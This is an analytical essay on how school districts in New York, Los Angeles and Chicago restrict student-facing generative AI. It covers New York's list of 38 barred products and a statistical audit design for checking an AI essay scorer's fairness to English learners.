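Alberto Carvalho, then the Los Angeles superintendent, dismissed parents' complaints about school devices as "newly informed privilege", according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits*. He considered giving every student a device a matter of equity. Parents who can testify until one in the morning are not a representative sample of all parents. In New York, 48% of the comments on the draft came from educators and 42% from parents, leaving at most a tenth from students and everyone else. Some families had wanted the AI high school, which had received a significant number of applications. Students' views are also more varied than those expressed at the rallies. The student member of New York's panel said many of her peers found AI helpful for mathematics and science when they used it with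 a purpose, and EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) describes mixed reactions among students in Los Angeles.

The campaigners can answer that the old arrangement was no more representative. At the September press conference, council member Lincoln Restler described a school where children were learning to read by talking to an AI program. He said the parents, teachers and principal all opposed it, but a small group in the education department pushed it anyway. The breadth of the council letter also suggests that support for the campaign extended beyond one neighbourhood. Still, a campaign can show that some people feel strongly without showing how many others agree. To find that out, a city could survey a random sample of families, including in languages other than English.

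The other worry is that some students will lose a useful tool. Janice Jackson, who once ran Chicago's schools, told Walker that technology has real benefits for students with special needs and those learning English. New York's exemptions address much of this concern, although Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor, criticised the city for a ban he wrongly described as "without exceptions". But a sixth-grader who only struggles with fractions isn't exempt, and her parents may not be able to afford a tutor or a good AI model at home.

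Whether the sixth-grader loses anything depends on the tool. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practicing mathematics. Those given an ordinary chatbot did much better while they had it, but once it was removed, they scored 17% worse than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided this harm. These findings support New York's decision to stop leaving the matter to a yellow light, but they give little reason to treat all generative AI alike. They also concern older students. The city promised to spend the year studying the technology's effects, but its only pilots are in high schools, so it will learn very little about whether a well-designed tool could help the sixth-grader.

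## Making sure an agreed change happens and lasts

On 2 September 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani promised that New York City would disable the AI features of "more than 38" programs its schools already used, or drop the programs. He didn't name any of them. Parents had won most of the rule they wanted, but they couldn't check on a child's laptop whether the city was following it. People who win a union clause, a regulator's order or a settlement can have the same problem.

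### From a promise to a check

Suppose the district with the essay scorer promises its teachers' union that the tool will treat English learners fairly. The union can hardly enforce that, because the district can reply that the tool already does. Five steps would give the promise some force:

1. The two sides restate it as something a stranger could check. "Fairly" might become a limit on how often the software marks English learners' essays much lower than teachers do.
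2. They name one person who must carry it out, and a date.
3. Someone tests the system after the change, preferably someone who neither sold it nor bought it.
4. The tester reports the result to the people who asked for the change, even if it embarrasses the district.
5. A failed test, or a missing one, triggers a consequence that both sides accepted in advance.

Denmark's data protection authority took the second step by giving 53 councils a deadline to explain their plans and a later deadline to comply. New York took the first step reasonably well but has struggled with the others.

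### New York's list of 38 products

The city's moratorium covers only student-facing uses of generative AI, which New York City Public Schools defines as AI that produces something new, such as a paragraph or a picture, when a user asks for it. A maths program that predicts which exercise a child needs next should therefore be allowed, but the moratorium probably covers one that writes her a hint.

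Real products are harder to sort into older AI and generative AI. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor interviewed for *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), points out that both work by prediction, and that even the feature that finishes a sentence in an email may now run on a generative model. He expected "weird, unexpected edge cases".

They arrived within weeks. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) published the names in October, after more than a month of requests, and asked the companies behind all 38 products about them. Several said their products didn't use the prohibited kind of AI and that they didn't know why the city had flagged them. The department replied that it was restricting features, not necessarily whole products, and was working with companies to find out which features they could switch off. A summary of foreign reporting by a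 Taiwanese outlet, 商傳媒's *紐約市禁逾38款學生用AI工具 部分廠商質疑產品誤上黑榜* (2026), gives some of the outcomes:

| Product | What happened | The dispute, if any |
|---|---|---|
| All In Learning, for assessments | The company switched off AI scoring, and the city let it continue in more than 100 schools | None |
| Magma Math | The company switched off AI hints, and the city cleared it on 5 October | None |
| Amira, a reading tutor | The city barred it completely, because it judged that the tutor couldn't work without AI | In September a city adviser had said Amira would just turn its AI off |
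| Wordly, a translation tool | The city listed it | The company says it uses no generative AI, and the policy exempts tools that English learners need |
| Read 180 and Arriba la Lectura, reading programs | The city listed them | The publisher, HMH, says they have no student-facing AI |
| Teaching Assistant, a chatbot | The city disabled it | The city had developed it with Microsoft |

The last entry is the easiest to explain, though it looks embarrassing. Students typed questions and the chatbot wrote answers, which is the kind of use the policy describes, and the chatbot wasn't one of the five pilots the city had approved for high schools. The Blaze probably described this tool when the city first tested it on 100 students. An official stressed at the time that the model and the data stayed inside the department's own systems. That was a good answer about privacy, but the new rule is about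 whether students are using generative AI at all.

HMH's case is harder for outsiders to settle. In September the mayor's education adviser said the AI components in the digital version of HMH's main reading curriculum would be turned off, while the company said that curriculum had no student-facing AI to turn off. A published test would show who was right. When the policy came out, Chalkbeat (2026) noted that the city hadn't explained how it would decide whether a company had removed enough AI. Leonie Haimson, who started the petition for a moratorium, has since warned against taking companies' word for it and called for an independent, more transparent review.

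The city promised an "exhaustive review" of every technology tool, covering safety, ethics and evidence of learning (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). But according to the department's policy page, the existing review checks data privacy and security, and the department does not yet have the capacity to assess bias or whether a tool helps students learn. A product that unfairly marks down English learners could therefore pass the current review.

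Reporting is weak as well. Staff can look up approved tools on a website that requires a department login. The department tells parents to ask the principal, and to take concerns to the school, its leadership team or the local education council. None of them can make a vendor change its software. The city says it will drop a product whose AI can't be turned off, but officials set out no clear way to make schools comply. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the policy. Michael Mulgrew, the teachers' union president, wanted the city to "start at the source" instead of leaving individual educators to work out afterwards whether their software was allowed (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*).

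The Amira case also shows that one refusal may achieve little. Two years after the department withdrew the tutor's contract, the company counted 222 schools using the tutor, up from a reported 162.

### Chicago's search filter

Google added AI summaries to the top of its search results, and they appeared on laptops that Chicago students already had, without the schools having chosen them. On 3 December 2026, school board member Karen Zaccor asked for an update at a committee meeting. Ed Wagner, the district's chief information officer, said his office would update its filters that night, test them over the next week and then block the summaries across the district. Kelleher (2026), in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*, reports that Wagner's office has also begun to look at other search engines.

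This promise is better than most because a named official made it in public to a board member who can ask about it again, and anyone with a school laptop can check it by typing in a question. But Wagner gave no date for finishing the rollout and didn't say how long the filter would stay. He also made the promise to a committee of a board that hands over to a newly elected one in January.

Parents have already run this kind of check in Los Angeles. The district had first told students not to interact with the summaries, which doesn't help much once a child has read the answer. Members of Schools Beyond Screens raised this at a meeting on Friday 13 November, and by Monday the summaries were gone. ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026) reports that the district announced nothing, so the group asked parents to send videos of their children's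 screens and then got the district to confirm the change. The parents know that the block works, but the district calls it a temporary suspension and they don't know when it will end.

New York instead asked Google to disable the summaries. *NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026) reports that the city had switched off the Gemini chatbot and Google's "AI Mode" on students' Chromebooks by early November, but the summaries still appeared. Filtering is quicker because it needs nobody's permission, but a filter has to recognise the summary on Google's page and could fail whenever Google redesigns it. A district that relies on a filter should repeat the search every week, which takes a minute.

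### An audit of the essay scorer

It takes one search to see an AI summary. An unfair mark is harder to spot, because any single low mark might be deserved. The union and the district would have to check a sample, and they might agree on these terms before the school year starts:

- **Sample.** In October they draw 50 essays by English learners at random from across the district.
- **Re-marking.** Two teachers mark each essay from 1 to 6 without seeing the software's mark, and a third settles any disagreement.
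- **Error.** An essay counts as an error if the software's mark is at least two points below the teachers'. A one-point gap doesn't count, because two good teachers often differ by that much.
- **Threshold.** The software may make errors on at most 10% of the sample, which is five essays.
- **Review date.** The district's assessment director publishes the result by 1 November, and repeats the check every term.
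- **Suspension.** If there are six or more errors, or no result by the date, the software's marks stop counting the next school day. They count again only after a new sample passes.

Because of the words "or no result by the date", whoever wants to keep the tool has to get the audit done. Without those words, a district that likes the tool could put off the audit and keep using it.

Suppose the teachers find seven errors in the 50 essays. That is 14%, so the district suspends the marks. The vendor will reasonably object that 50 essays are too few, since the error rate across all English learners' essays could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27% (a 95% confidence interval). But a small sample can also hurt the students. If the teachers had found five errors, the tool would have passed, although its true error rate could have been as high as 22%.

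The parties can work out beforehand how often the check will get it wrong. If the software's true error rate is p, the chance of exactly k errors in n essays is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k essays out of n. Take a scorer that makes errors on 15% of essays, half as many again as the limit allows. Adding up the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 errors in 50 essays gives 0.22, so this scorer would pass the audit 22% of the time and fail it 78% of the time. The same sum for other cases gives:

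| Essays re-marked | Errors that trigger suspension | Chance of suspension if the true rate is 5% | If it is 15% | If it is 20% | Teachers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 8% | 60% | 79% | 7 hours |
| 50 | 6 | 4% | 78% | 95% | 17 hours |
| 200 | 21 | under 1% | 97% | over 99% | 67 hours |

The last column assumes that two teachers spend ten minutes each on every essay. Marking a sample of 20 takes little time but would miss a scorer with a 15% error rate two times in five. A sample of 200 would catch such a scorer nearly every time, but marking it would take almost two working weeks. The district could start with 50 and mark another 150 only if the first result is close to the limit. No sample size helps much with a scorer whose true error rate is exactly 10%. With 50 essays, it would be suspended 38% of the time by chance, so both sides should expect an occasional false alarm.

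This audit can show that the software marks English learners too low, but not that it treats them worse than other students, because it might mark everyone too low. To check that, the teachers would also have to re-mark a sample of other students' essays, and small samples are even less useful for comparisons. If both groups' error rates are near 10%, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 12 percentage points either way with 50 essays per group, and still about 6 points with 200.

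### When the product changes

A scorer that passes on 1 November may be running on a different model by 15 November. Google turned on its Gemini chatbot for many school students in August 2026, then changed course in November. New York's schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that schools may have more AI tools than the 38 on the list, partly because companies add AI to software in updates. He said vendors "absolutely must communicate" such changes.

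The obvious safeguard is a contract clause that requires vendors to give notice of changes. Naveed Hasan, who sits on the panel that votes on New York's education contracts, wants to go further and bar companies from changing software the city has already bought unless the city agrees. The city would miss some improvements under such a rule, and security fixes would need an exception. A small vendor that rents its model from an AI company may be unable to promise this, because the AI company can retire the old version.

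The district can protect itself with less work by keeping the 50 essays and the teachers' marks, with the names removed. It runs the same essays through the scorer after each update, and once a month in case an update goes unannounced. No teacher has to mark anything for these checks, and a drop like the one in October would show up the same day. Since a language model can give the same essay different marks, the district should run each essay several times. It should also replace some of the essays every term, or the vendor could tune the software to those 50.

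### When staff go around the rule

If the tool fails its audit and is banned, the teacher has to mark 140 essays by hand, which takes more than 23 hours at ten minutes each. She could instead paste them into a chatbot through her own account, where the district has no contract, no records and nothing to audit. The extra hours that month give her a strong reason to do so, though there appears to be no reliable count of how many teachers do this.

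A rule about an activity is harder to evade here than a list of products. New York forbids staff to use AI for grading, so using a personal account would also break the rule. The district would still struggle to detect breaches, and searching teachers' private accounts would be intrusive and probably unlawful. It would do better to remove teachers' reason to break the rule, by setting fewer essays or paying for marking time while the scorer is off. The district should budget for this before it agrees to automatic suspension of the scorer.

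Staff can also obey a rule and still disappoint the people who fought for it. For *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*, Gould (2026) spoke to students who had found AI in teachers' slideshows and quizzes, and in a large poster of one school's hawk mascot. The policy allows all of these uses, so better enforcement wouldn't stop them. Students who wanted an AI-free school would have to ask for a different rule.

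### When a rule expires or leaders change their minds

The moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles each cover one school year and could lapse if nobody acts. The usual safeguard is a review before the end date. New York has one planned, but the city could hold the review and still let the rule lapse. A stronger safeguard would keep the moratorium in force until the panel votes in public to replace it. However, the restriction could then remain after the reasons for it no longer apply, and a sixth-grader who would benefit from a good tutoring program would have to wait for a busy panel to consider it.

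The first school bans on ChatGPT ended much sooner than their supporters wanted. Los Angeles and New York blocked the chatbot, followed by Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland, according to Mills Rodrigo. New York put it on a list of restricted websites with Netflix, Roblox and YouTube. In May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote that "knee-jerk fear and risk overlooked the potential" of the technology, as Education Week reported, and encouraged schools to explore it. By August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, was also considering a looser policy.

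Banks and Carvalho were both in charge when the bans began, and both changed their minds within months. They may well have been right, since students could use ChatGPT on their phones anyway. But an entry on a list of blocked websites is about the weakest kind of rule, because an administrator can delete it without holding a vote or giving a reason.

If the rule is in a board policy, someone has to propose reversing it at a public meeting. A union contract protects it until the contract expires, and a state law protects it for longer. Each takes more work to win and is harder to correct if it turns out to be a mistake. If New York had made its permissive draft of March 2026 a law, the parents who got rid of it by September would probably still be campaigning.
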